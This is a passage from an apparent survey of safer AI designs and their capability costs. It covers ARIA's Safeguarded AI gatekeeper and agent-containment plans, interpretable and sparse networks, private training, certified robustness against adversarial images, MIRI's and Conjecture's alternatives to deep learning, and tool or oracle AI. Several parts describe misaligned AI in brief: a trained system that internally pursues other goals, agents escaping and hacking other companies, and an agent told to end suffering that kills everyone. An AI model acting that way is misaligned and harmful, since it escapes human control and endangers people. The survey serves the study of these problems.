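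These replies work best for systems with known parts and a safe state to fall back on. A grid can disconnect some customers, but there may be no safe fallback halfway through surgery. Overestimating the range of possible conditions also reduces performance, because a controller that must handle 50 gigawatts of demand has to keep more power stations running than one that plans for 45. The loss grows with the modellers' uncertainty. Measured errors help only when future conditions resemble those in which they were measured. Guarantees of this type therefore look plausible for a grid or an insulin pump, but very far off for a general-purpose assistant.

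### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put the idea into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that David Dalrymple designed for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research. Its original thesis, from early 2024, had a political aim as well as a technical one. The programme was meant to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper".

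In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning arm, a competition for £18 million to fund a specialised team that would develop AI able to use the programme's verification tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the leading models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA had become more likely than not to reject every applicant. It moved the money to developing the tools. Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would train their models on them, since a proof has to cover every case and is therefore harder for a model to game than a set of tests.

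ARIA later dropped a planned round of funding for systems that control physical processes. The round was meant to demonstrate a much safer way of offering AI to customers than an open-ended chatbot. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the plan depended on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, which events had since ruled out. Existing projects in the area, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, continue to their scheduled end.

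Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. Her thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI*, states that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. In Kokotajlo's terms, the gatekeeper was not date-competitive. Companies had put powerful general-purpose systems on the market long before the programme, due to finish at the end of 2027, could offer an alternative.

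The applications are now in cybersecurity, where the physical world complicates proofs much less. A program's behaviour follows from its code, although a proof still depends on assumptions about the hardware and the attacker. In DARPA's earlier HACMS programme, formally verified software, including a core operating-system component called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by security experts on real vehicles, among them a manned helicopter. Verification did not spread widely afterwards, because the labour of proving grew too quickly with the size of the program. ARIA hopes AI can now do that labour and is spending £22 million on eight projects to test this.

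Ammann acknowledges that this concentrates trust in the specifications and the assumptions behind them, which people will still have to examine carefully. Part of the programme is research into better ways to examine them, such as using software to search for edge cases and hidden assumptions. Another part concerns who should decide what level of risk is acceptable, which a proof cannot settle.

The change of plan also narrowed what the guarantees cover. A gatekeeper would have limited what a powerful AI system could do, whereas the new tools mostly verify what AI systems make, and a model that writes a flawless firewall may still behave badly elsewhere. The funded work does include software for containing AI agents. A proof might show that this software never lets an agent open a forbidden network connection, but it would not cover what the agent does through connections its owner permits.

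## Neural networks built to be readable or to carry guarantees

A proof about the software that contains an AI agent does not make the network inside the agent easier to understand. Other researchers have changed the networks themselves, so that people can read part of the calculation or rely on a mathematical guarantee about the result. The loss of capability is easier to measure here than it was for MYCIN or Cyc, because an engineer can train similar networks with and without the change and compare them.

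### Concept bottlenecks

A network that grades arthritis from a knee X-ray normally goes straight from the pixels to a grade. Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the work into two steps. The first part of the network estimates concepts that a radiologist would recognise, such as whether bone spurs are present. The second part predicts the grade from those estimates alone:

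c = φ(x), y = ψ(c)

Here x is the image, c the list of concept scores and y the grade. If ψ is a weighted sum, a doctor can see how much each concept added to the grade, much as with the additive models for pneumonia. A doctor who sees that the network missed a bone spur can correct that concept's score and get a new grade.

Koh's team reported accuracy comparable to ordinary networks in grading knee X-rays and identifying bird species. But the training images had to be labeled with concepts as well as answers. *Sparse Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) lists the expense of this labeling among the approach's main limitations, along with lower accuracy. Accuracy falls when the answer depends on something missing from the list of concepts, because the second step uses only the listed concepts.

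*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) identified a more basic problem. Nothing in the image that affected a concept's score matched the concept's meaning. A network could therefore report bone spurs while responding to something else in the picture. Koh's team had favoured training both steps together, which rewards the network for a correct grade even if the score labelled "bone spurs" carries other information.

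### Steerling, a language model with 33,000 named concepts

A language model would need concepts for almost everything people write about, far too many to label by hand, so the start-up Guide Labs automated the labelling. Its software extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them into about 33,000 concepts, such as "Mediterranean cuisine", and marked where they occurred in more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The company trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the result and released it in February 2026 (Guide Labs, *Steerling-8B*, 2026).

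Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain how it works. Just before Steerling produces a token, it rebuilds its internal state as the sum of three parts. One part comes from the named concepts, another from about 100,000 concepts that emerged in training without labels, and the third is a residual containing whatever is left. The final step is linear, so the score of each candidate token y splits exactly into three terms:

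score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

Here k, u and ε are the named, unnamed and residual parts, and W_y is the set of weights for that token. A user might find that the concept "Mediterranean cuisine" raised the score of the word "olive" the most, and could then turn it down to change the text without retraining the model.

Measured by the size of these terms, concepts account for about 88% of the model's predictions and the residual for the rest. But the 88% includes the unnamed concepts, so the share a reader could follow is smaller. The split also covers only the last step, and an ordinary opaque network still determines which concepts are active.

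A LessWrong post, also called *Steerling-8B*, objected that training a model on its own explanations could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no real effect on its decisions. The exact sum partly answers this objection, because the concept terms do determine the scores, but it doesn't guarantee that each concept matches its label. When Guide Labs had a language model rate how well the words each concept promotes fit its label, the average was 3.77 out of 5.

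Guide Labs also says that Steerling can trace its output to training data, but this is a weaker kind of explanation. The software looks up passages that resemble the output, and Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that resemblance does not establish what caused the output.

### What Steerling's readability cost

The technical report compares Steerling with six open models of similar size, released between 2023 and early 2025. The computation estimates below come from Guide Labs' summary, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). The last column leaves out the two mathematics tests.

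| Model | Training computation, relative to Steerling | Average of seven tests | Average without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1x | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | about 2x | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2x | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2x | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4x | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5x | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | about 16x | 60.0 | 71.1 |

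Guide Labs says Steerling performs within about 10% of these models on average and outperforms those trained with similar amounts of computation. The second claim leaves out LLaDA, which used about as much computation as LLaMA 2 and scored ten points higher than Steerling. LLaDA is also the closest match to Steerling in design. Both are diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of always writing from left to right.

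Steerling leads LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek only because of its mathematics scores. Without them, it is behind every other model in the table. A late stage of training on text rich in mathematics and code raised its score on a test of school word problems from 14.0 to 44.4, while LLaMA 2 scored 13.1.

None of this isolates the effect of readability on performance, because the models also differ in their training data and computation. Guide Labs ran a better test by training much smaller models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computation. The company concludes that the module reduces performance by a small amount that does not grow with scale. This is plausible, since the module makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling. The company expects this share to fall below 1% in the largest models, though that assumes they would need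 no more concepts than Steerling.

The evidence still comes from models well below the level of the leading ones. Guide Labs predicted Steerling's performance by extrapolating from the small models across a roughly thousandfold increase in computation. The prediction was close but slightly optimistic. Steerling's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 2.72 instead of the predicted 2.61. Comparing Steerling with an opaque model trained on the same text with the same amount of computation would measure much more directly how much capability the readable design loses.

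### Networks with most of their connections removed

A concept bottleneck makes only the end of the calculation readable. Researchers at OpenAI tried to make the rest readable by removing nearly all of the network's connections.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Ordinary networks are hard to read in large part because they spread one concept across many neurons, which a network cannot easily do with so few connections per neuron.

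The team then chose 20 simple tasks and, for each one, searched for the smallest circuit (a set of neurons and connections) that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary "dense" network that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head, a component that copies information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end, where the network produces the matching mark.

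Reading a circuit can also reveal how the model will fail. In another task, a model had to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The researchers found that it estimated the depth of nesting by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. This suggested that a very long list would dilute the signal, and the model did make mistakes on long lists. Dense models of similar ability, which the team had not analyzed in this way, also made mistakes on long lists.

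Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the lag formula puts sparse models 2.6 to 3.9 years behind dense ones in training. This holds only if sparse models benefit from every efficiency gain that dense models do.

Sparse neural networks, in which most weights are zero, probably can't run as efficiently as dense ones because of the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 989 trillion operations a second in the circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion in its other circuits. Scattered zeros break up the blocks. Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for sparse networks would be less efficient, because it would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place. This is close to Sara Hooker's "hardware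 lottery", in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware, except that new hardware would not remove the whole disadvantage.

OpenAI's researchers do not expect to build leading models this way. In a post also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they say they hope to produce a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, and use it to develop a theory of how such models work. Even this smaller goal is far off. They had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day to explain.

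Later work has supported the claim about readability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could explain many of the remaining weights one at a time, which was not true of weights in dense models.

Another kind of sparsity may add less overhead. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) did not restrict the weights but allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at once. To measure readability, they had a language model describe what each neuron responds to, then predict from the description when it would be active. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with equal loss and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons in those layers to match the dense model's loss. That is far less than a hundredfold overhead, but the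 model had only five layers and was trained on short children's stories.

### Explaining ordinary models after training

Developers can avoid losing performance by training the most capable model they can and studying it afterwards. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the first one's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very large list. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) used this method and reported 16 million features in GPT-4. Studying the model this way did not change it, so its performance for users stayed the same.

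The drawback is that the explanation may be wrong. Madsen and colleagues point out that finding information inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that results often change with details that should not matter. It also reports that researchers pay more attention to whether people can understand an explanation than to whether it is faithful, which rewards persuasive explanations over accurate ones.

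It is hard to check a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4 because nobody knows what it should find. Korznikov and colleagues could check one on their own model, where they knew exactly which neurons were active and what each contributed. The contributions the autoencoder recovered scored an average of 0.47 against the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. A related tool, the transcoder, which imitates what a layer does as well as what it produces, scored 0.71. A readable model can therefore be useful for testing the tools people use on unreadable ones, even if nobody deploys it.

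OpenAI's team also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. In principle, a developer could build a sparse copy of only the most important parts of a leading model's behaviour, such as deception, and incur the hundredfold overhead on a small fraction of the work. So far the bridges have worked on quotation marks and, less strongly, on colons.

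### Training that limits what a model learns from any one text

Language models can memorise parts of their training text, including private details, and someone who types the right opening words may get the rest back. Differential privacy limits this risk with a guarantee about the training process. Let D be a set of training data and D′ the same set with one example removed. Training is (ε, δ)-private if, for every set S of possible resulting models,

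P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. If ε is 0 and δ is 0, the example has no influence at all. Larger values allow more.

The usual method adds three things to ordinary training. In ordinary training, a program computes the direction in which to adjust the weights for each example, called a gradient, and averages the gradients over a batch.

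1. The program clips each example's gradient to a maximum length, so that no single example can move the model far. If the maximum is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
2. It adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients, enough to hide whether any one example was in the batch.
3. It keeps an account of the privacy lost. Each update reveals a little about the data, and the total over all updates must stay within the chosen ε and δ.

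Private training takes a lot of compute because it needs very large batches to average out the noise. Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters. If each example's gradient is limited to a length of 1, the report *VaultGemma* (2025) implies noise with a standard deviation of about 0.61 for every weight. Averaged over a batch of 1,000 examples, the noise across a billion weights would have a length of about 19, while the averaged gradient could be no longer than 1. Google used batches of about 518,000 examples, which reduces the length of the noise to about 0.04.

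VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens in 100,000 updates, making roughly four passes through its training data. By a standard estimate, its training took at least three times as much computation as Steerling's, though Steerling has eight times as many parameters.

The report compares VaultGemma with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019.

| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
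|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical problems) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement, Sinha and McKenna (2025) conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. This is slightly generous, since GPT-2 was nearly six years old and still did better than the private model on two of the five tests. The comparison also matches models by size, so it leaves out the extra computation that private training requires.

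A year later, researchers were still using VaultGemma to study what models lose when they are trained for privacy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) scored the factual accuracy of text written by VaultGemma, GPT-2 and Gemma 3. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, almost the same as GPT-2's 39.1% and well below Gemma 3's 50.4%. On AI topics, it did much better than GPT-2 (43.2% to 27.7%), perhaps because GPT-2's training text was much older.

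In return, Google guaranteed an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. This means that including a given passage in the training data can make any outcome of training at most about 7.4 (e²) times as likely, plus a tiny allowance for δ. Google also tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checking whether it continued with the next 50. Google found no exact or approximate copying, although every other Gemma model it tested had copied some text.

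The guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. For seven copies together, the standard bound raises ε from 2 to 14, and e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, which is too large to offer much protection. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that VaultGemma can generally repeat a fact that appears in many sequences, and they recommend protecting each user instead where the data make clear who wrote what.

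### A certified radius around an image

An attacker can often fool an image classifier by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Engineers can train a network to resist known attacks, but a cleverer attack may still work. Randomized smoothing rules out every attack below a certain size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes how to apply it to large images.

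The program makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and has the network classify them all. The most common answer wins. If p_A is the probability of the winning answer on a noisy copy, p_B that of the runner-up, and σ the standard deviation of the noise, no change smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

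The method works because an attacker who moves the image a short distance moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. A shift of length d can lower the winner's share from p_A to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). In the example, this lower bound reaches one half when d is 0.64, the shortest shift at which the runner-up could tie.

The radius is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. A typical colour image for these networks has about 150,000 values, so an attacker who spread a change of 0.64 evenly could alter each by less than half a step on a screen's 256-level brightness scale. The guarantee does not cover a sticker on a road sign or a photograph taken from an unusual angle. It is also statistical, because the program has to estimate p_A from a limited number of noisy copies.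 Every answer requires running the network many times.

Accuracy falls because the network has to recognise noisy images. Adding more noise allows a larger radius but lowers accuracy further. In 2019, the best smoothed classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, provably classified 49% of images correctly under any change smaller than about 0.5. Later that year, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* raised this to 56% by attacking the smoothed classifier during training.

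*Robust and Accurate* (2022) shows how much such a guarantee can reduce accuracy on ordinary, unattacked images. Its system sends each image either to a standard network or to a certified one trained with heavy noise (σ = 1). Accuracy was 83.4% when every image went to the standard network, which gave no guarantees, and 59.8% when every image went to the certified network. Sending about 78% of images to the certified network gave 70.8% accuracy. Certification accounts for somewhat less than the full gap of nearly 24 points between the two networks, because the certified network was also an older and weaker type.

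### Which costs have fallen

The drawbacks of safer methods have shrunk most where those methods can build on the dominant approach. Smoothing can be added to any classifier, so it benefits when classifiers improve. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised certified accuracy considerably by using an existing image generator to remove the noise from pictures before passing them to an ordinary classifier. Concept bottlenecks have benefited from automated labelling. In 2020 they depended on people to label images, but by 2026 software could label a trillion tokens. This reduced the extra development work, but did not settle whether the labels are right.

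VaultGemma could benefit from only some of its rivals' progress. It used the same training data as an ordinary Gemma 2 model and much of the same architecture. But Sinha and McKenna found that private training works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than usual, so developers who use it can't simply copy the methods used to train the leading models. Weight-sparse networks benefit least because they can't make full use of the chips that made dense networks cheap. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described weight-sparse networks as costly and hard to scale.

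Few of these methods have reached ordinary users. Weight-sparse models are research tools. Steerling's weights are public, and in June 2026 the company opened Clarity, a platform based on it, as an invitation-only research preview (Plant and Guo, 2026, *Introducing Clarity*). Private training is more widely used, but mainly in small models. Google has used it for the models that suggest the next word on its phone keyboard. Those models are trained on people's own messages, and a slightly worse suggestion matters little to the user.

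## Attempts to replace deep learning with a cleaner foundation

Concept bottlenecks, sparse weights and private training all keep gradient descent, the basic method of deep learning, in which a program repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error. This method finds weights that work without anyone deciding how they should work. Some alignment researchers concluded that the method itself was the problem and looked for another way to build AI.

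### MIRI's search for an alternative to gradient descent

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian nonprofit where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, began its attempt to find a cleaner foundation than deep learning in 2017. MIRI's *2018 Update*, written by Nate Soares, then its executive director, describes the aims. The most ambitious was a new basis for optimisation, the process of searching for settings or plans that achieve a goal, that would be as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent and possible to align from the start. MIRI also wanted to find parts of thinking that could be made transparent without returning to the purely symbolic AI of earlier decades.

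Soares based his case against deep learning on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that got copied, but it produced people who want ice cream and use birth control. Gradient descent might likewise select a network for doing one thing well and produce a system that internally pursues something else. The comparison shows how training could go wrong, but it is weak evidence of how often it will, because developers can, however imperfectly, inspect a network and change the selection criteria partway through training, which had no equivalent in evolution.

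MIRI was not trying to beat machine learning on computational efficiency, speed of development or ease of deployment. Soares wrote that the new algorithms would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon. He thought the research might produce something like interval arithmetic. An ordinary program gives the square root of 2 as a single rounded number, with an error the user can't see. Interval arithmetic gives two numbers, such as 1.4142 and 1.4143, and guarantees that the true answer lies between them. It doesn't make the calculation faster, and people use it only to find out how large the error could be.

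If the research had turned out like that, safety would have been developers' only reason to adopt it. Soares also considered that the work might resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a cat by itself but was central to discovering methods that can. A theory of that kind might help other people build powerful AI sooner.

### The decision not to publish

Partly for this reason, MIRI decided to keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares also cited the time it takes to explain half-formed ideas, and researchers' reports that they thought more freely in private, where they didn't have to worry about an idea's consequences before having it. MIRI expected the policy to reduce feedback from outsiders, make recruiting harder, and make it harder for donors to judge whether the work deserved support.

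In 2018 Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares reported that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work.

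Outsiders are much less able to judge. MIRI's two accounts don't describe a single algorithm from the programme, so a reader can't tell whether any of its programs learned to do a task, or how much computation they needed compared with gradient descent. Without that figure, nobody can quantify the alignment tax. Secrecy also made the failure less useful to other groups. If MIRI found an obstacle that would stop anyone, knowing about it could save them years, and if MIRI made an avoidable mistake, someone else could correct it.

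### Conjecture's cognitive emulation

Conjecture, a start-up that Connor Leahy co-founded in 2022, proposed a different replacement in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023). It wanted to build systems that were "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". These systems would reproduce the steps of human reasoning without simulating a brain. Each step could use ordinary code or a neural network, as long as it did what it was supposed to and nothing else. A system for checking contracts might list each party's obligations, find the relevant laws, compare the two and draft a note, and a lawyer could inspect the result of each step.

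Conjecture used the word "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone knowing how. It accepted that useful systems would need some Magic, but wanted engineers to use as little as possible and to keep track of where it was. It modeled this approach on the programming language Rust, which normally prevents certain memory errors and makes programmers mark any code that gives up this protection as "unsafe".

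The safety argument was that people have long experience with human abilities and failings. Laws, audits and management are designed for people who cannot read a million documents overnight or invent a weapon in an afternoon. Existing institutions could therefore cope with an AI system if engineers understood it well enough to keep it within the human range. As a test, Conjecture suggested that cognitive emulations should be able to replace the people in any process without changing much about how the process behaves. It acknowledged that a malicious or careless user could still do great harm.

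Conjecture also admitted that this was a slower path to AGI. In a footnote, it compared the approach to Deep Blue, IBM's 1990s chess computer, which needed a lot of specialised human work and was far weaker than AlphaZero, a later program that learned by playing against itself. Richard Sutton used chess to argue that researchers should stop building human knowledge into their systems. Conjecture seems to have agreed with Sutton about which method was more powerful, but recommended the other because it was safer.

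The proposal left out most technical details because Conjecture did not want to help companies racing to build more powerful systems. This made its safety claims hard to assess. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* argues that outsiders would have to take the system's safety on trust, much as they do with black boxes. It adds that others might copy a new architecture without its safety properties after learning only that it worked. This seems right for a system that works very well. Fewer developers would copy a cognitive emulation that was slow and only as capable as a person, though it would also have fewer customers.

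### What Conjecture built

By the end of 2024, Conjecture had released Tactics, a platform for building and running AI applications, and an early version of a programming language, CTAC. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) placed these in the first two of five phases. Cognitive emulation was the fifth, although they said they had already done some work on it.

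Conjecture's simplest example was a single line of code that asks a language model for a random fluffy mammal. A programmer can read the line, but it doesn't reveal how the language model picks the animal. Conjecture's tools therefore put a more orderly structure around deep learning without replacing it. The company's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* says it intends to build AI from components and use language models "sparingly". How much safety this adds depends on how much of the difficult thinking still happens inside the language model.

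The structure can become messy too. Leahy and Alfour took inspiration from Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 plays the game Minecraft by writing short programs that can call earlier ones. People can read the programs, so in principle they can see everything the system has learned to do. Some programs were sensible, such as one for making a chest, but others were clumsy and overlapping, with names like "mineFiveCoalOresV2". Digital Equipment Corporation's engineers had struggled with the same kind of growth in XCON's rules, and Leahy and Alfour still had to find a way to prevent it.

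They also proposed an "empty language model", which would learn patterns of language and reasoning but no facts. Engineers would then add facts one at a time and check what the model concluded from each. For example, a hospital could add a drug's dosage and see whether the model wrongly applied it to children. Conjecture could not afford to train such a model, so it studied how to add knowledge to existing ones in a controlled way. Leahy and Alfour reported significant progress but called the research highly speculative. They gave no results comparing a cognitive emulation with an ordinary language model on the same task.

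In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was coming to an end.

### Russell's well-understood components

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, has long argued that developers should make safe AI instead of building powerful AI and then trying to make it safe. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposed machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from human behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, since their wish to do so is evidence that it is doing something wrong. But to be confident that a system has this uncertainty, engineers need to know where it represents goals and how it uses them, and nobody can identify either in a large neural network.

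Russell therefore favours systems made from parts with a clear meaning, such as logic and probability, and a theory of how the parts combine. One example is a program that Russell helped design to detect secret nuclear tests from vibrations in the ground. Its designers wrote down how earthquakes and explosions produce signals at monitoring stations around the world. The program then applies Bayes' rule:

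P(events | signals) ∝ P(signals | events) × P(events)

The program looks for the set of events that best explains the signals, taking into account how common such events are. If it reports an explosion that did not happen, a seismologist can check whether the error came from the assumed wave speed, noise at a station or the search. This readable design was also more capable than the software already in use, missing far fewer real events.

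However, physicists already had equations for how vibrations travel through the earth, and nobody has comparable ones for a legal dispute or a conversation with a frightened patient. The same difficulty in modeling the world limits guaranteed safe AI, an approach Russell has also supported. Even when each part of a system is clear, the parts can interact in confusing ways, as XCON's rules did. Russell therefore calls for a theory of how parts combine, but no such theory yet covers a system as general as a language model.

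### Christiano's case for prosaic alignment

In 2016, shortly before MIRI began its search, Paul Christiano argued for working on "prosaic" AI, meaning powerful AI built with roughly the methods developers already have. He claimed only that developers might build such AI. If they did, a theory designed for another type of AI could be ready on time and still not apply to the AI they had built.

Working on existing methods also let researchers run experiments immediately instead of guessing what future systems would look like. If someone later discovered a better way to build AI, it would probably still involve learning from data, so many of the lessons would carry over. And if the work failed, a clear demonstration that nobody could align these methods would give developers a strong reason to agree not to scale them up.

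Christiano's premise has held up well. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2016, and developers still train them by gradient descent.

None of this proves that prosaic alignment will succeed. MIRI expected that even major progress on making current systems more robust would leave them too opaque to align. If that is correct, deep learning systems are effectively impossible to align at high levels of capability, and a foundation that takes decades longer would be worth waiting for. But waiting would help only if nobody built a highly capable unaligned system in the meantime. Leahy and Alfour's plan explicitly assumed that humanity would choose not to go straight for superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. They referred readers to a separate proposal, *A Narrow Path*, for the policies this would require.

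Christiano and these critics therefore agree more than they seem to. They mainly differ over how likely it is that deep learning can be aligned without giving up too much, and whether working on a replacement is a good use of the time left. Anyone who prefers the slower foundation has to be fairly optimistic about coordination, and recent experience gives limited support for that optimism. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, for instance, dropped its focus on gatekeepers partly because timely international agreement had come to look less likely.

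### Hubinger's four criteria

Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, published *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* in 2020. In a summary for MIRI, Hubinger described it as an attempt to explain the leading prosaic proposals in a unified way. It judged each proposal by four criteria: outer alignment, inner alignment, training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. Outer alignment concerns whether the goal used in training is one that people would actually want a system to pursue, and inner alignment concerns whether the trained system pursues it.

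Researchers had worried before about whether safer designs could compete, but Hubinger's review gave competitiveness the same formal standing as safety. A proposal could score perfectly on both kinds of alignment and still have a serious flaw if developers would not use it. Soares had said that MIRI's foundation wasn't meant to match machine learning on efficiency or speed of development, so it would have struggled with training competitiveness. Cognitive emulation would have had more trouble with performance competitiveness, because it was supposed to stay within the human range while its rivals went beyond it.

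Both criteria assume that less careful developers can compete freely. If an international ban on the most dangerous systems were enforced, a safer design would compete only with other legal ones, and a design that looks uncompetitive today might be good enough. The criteria are better for predicting what developers will adopt under present conditions than for deciding what would be worth building if those conditions changed.

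### Ideas, money and time

A shortage of money doesn't explain why MIRI stopped. In 2020 it received about $6.4 million and expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in total, including on a research team of about 20. The LessWrong version of *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* described the funding situation as good, and MIRI held no fundraiser that winter. Soares did not list money among the possible causes of failure. MIRI's budget may have been too small to replace deep learning, given that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. But in 2018 MIRI was looking mainly for people who could do the work, and a larger budget would not necessarily have helped it find them.

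Money mattered more at Conjecture, which could not pay for the empty language model. Even so, Leahy and Alfour wrote that poor software infrastructure had slowed them more than a lack of research ideas or problems in carrying out those ideas. That helps explain why a company with such a radical aim spent so much effort on a platform for web applications. It also means the company never properly tested its central idea.

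Time was a problem for both. Soares said that MIRI had lost hope partly because it was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. A separate foundation also shares few of deep learning's yearly efficiency gains, so it can become less competitive even while researchers make real progress on it.

The leaders of both projects have since turned to slowing the AI race. Leahy joined ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares published a book in 2025 arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) described OpenAI's agents escaping and hacking other companies, and appealed for "all hands on deck".

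Campaigning for an international halt makes sense if lack of time was the main obstacle, because a halt would let slower research catch up. Extra time would not help if the ideas were wrong, which Soares could not rule out for MIRI's programme in 2020. Conjecture closed without having shown that a chain of human-like steps could do difficult work while a language model did only a small part of the reasoning. The dangers of deep learning might still justify a halt, but these two projects offer little evidence that researchers would produce a working replacement in the extra years.

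## Systems that answer questions but do not act

A developer who has no replacement for deep learning can still limit what a neural network does. If the danger comes mainly from systems that pursue goals in the world, a system with no goals and no way to act should be much safer, even if nobody can interpret its weights. One such design, called an oracle, only answers questions. Another, called a tool, works out the likely results of various options and shows them to a person, who chooses one. The obvious drawback of both is that they take up the person's time.

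### Karnofsky's case for tools

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tools in a 2012 critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a post that reprints this part of the critique, begins with the example of Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the driver the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. The program has no incentive to deceive the driver, because it gains nothing from the driver's choice.

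Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that start with the same instruction, to calculate the action that would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool describes it, along with its likely results and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can always leave the execution out. *Tools versus agents* illustrates why this might matter. If someone asks a program to prevent human suffering, it might come up with two plans, killing everyone and curing every disease. An agent could carry out the first, but a person reading a tool's list would reject it.

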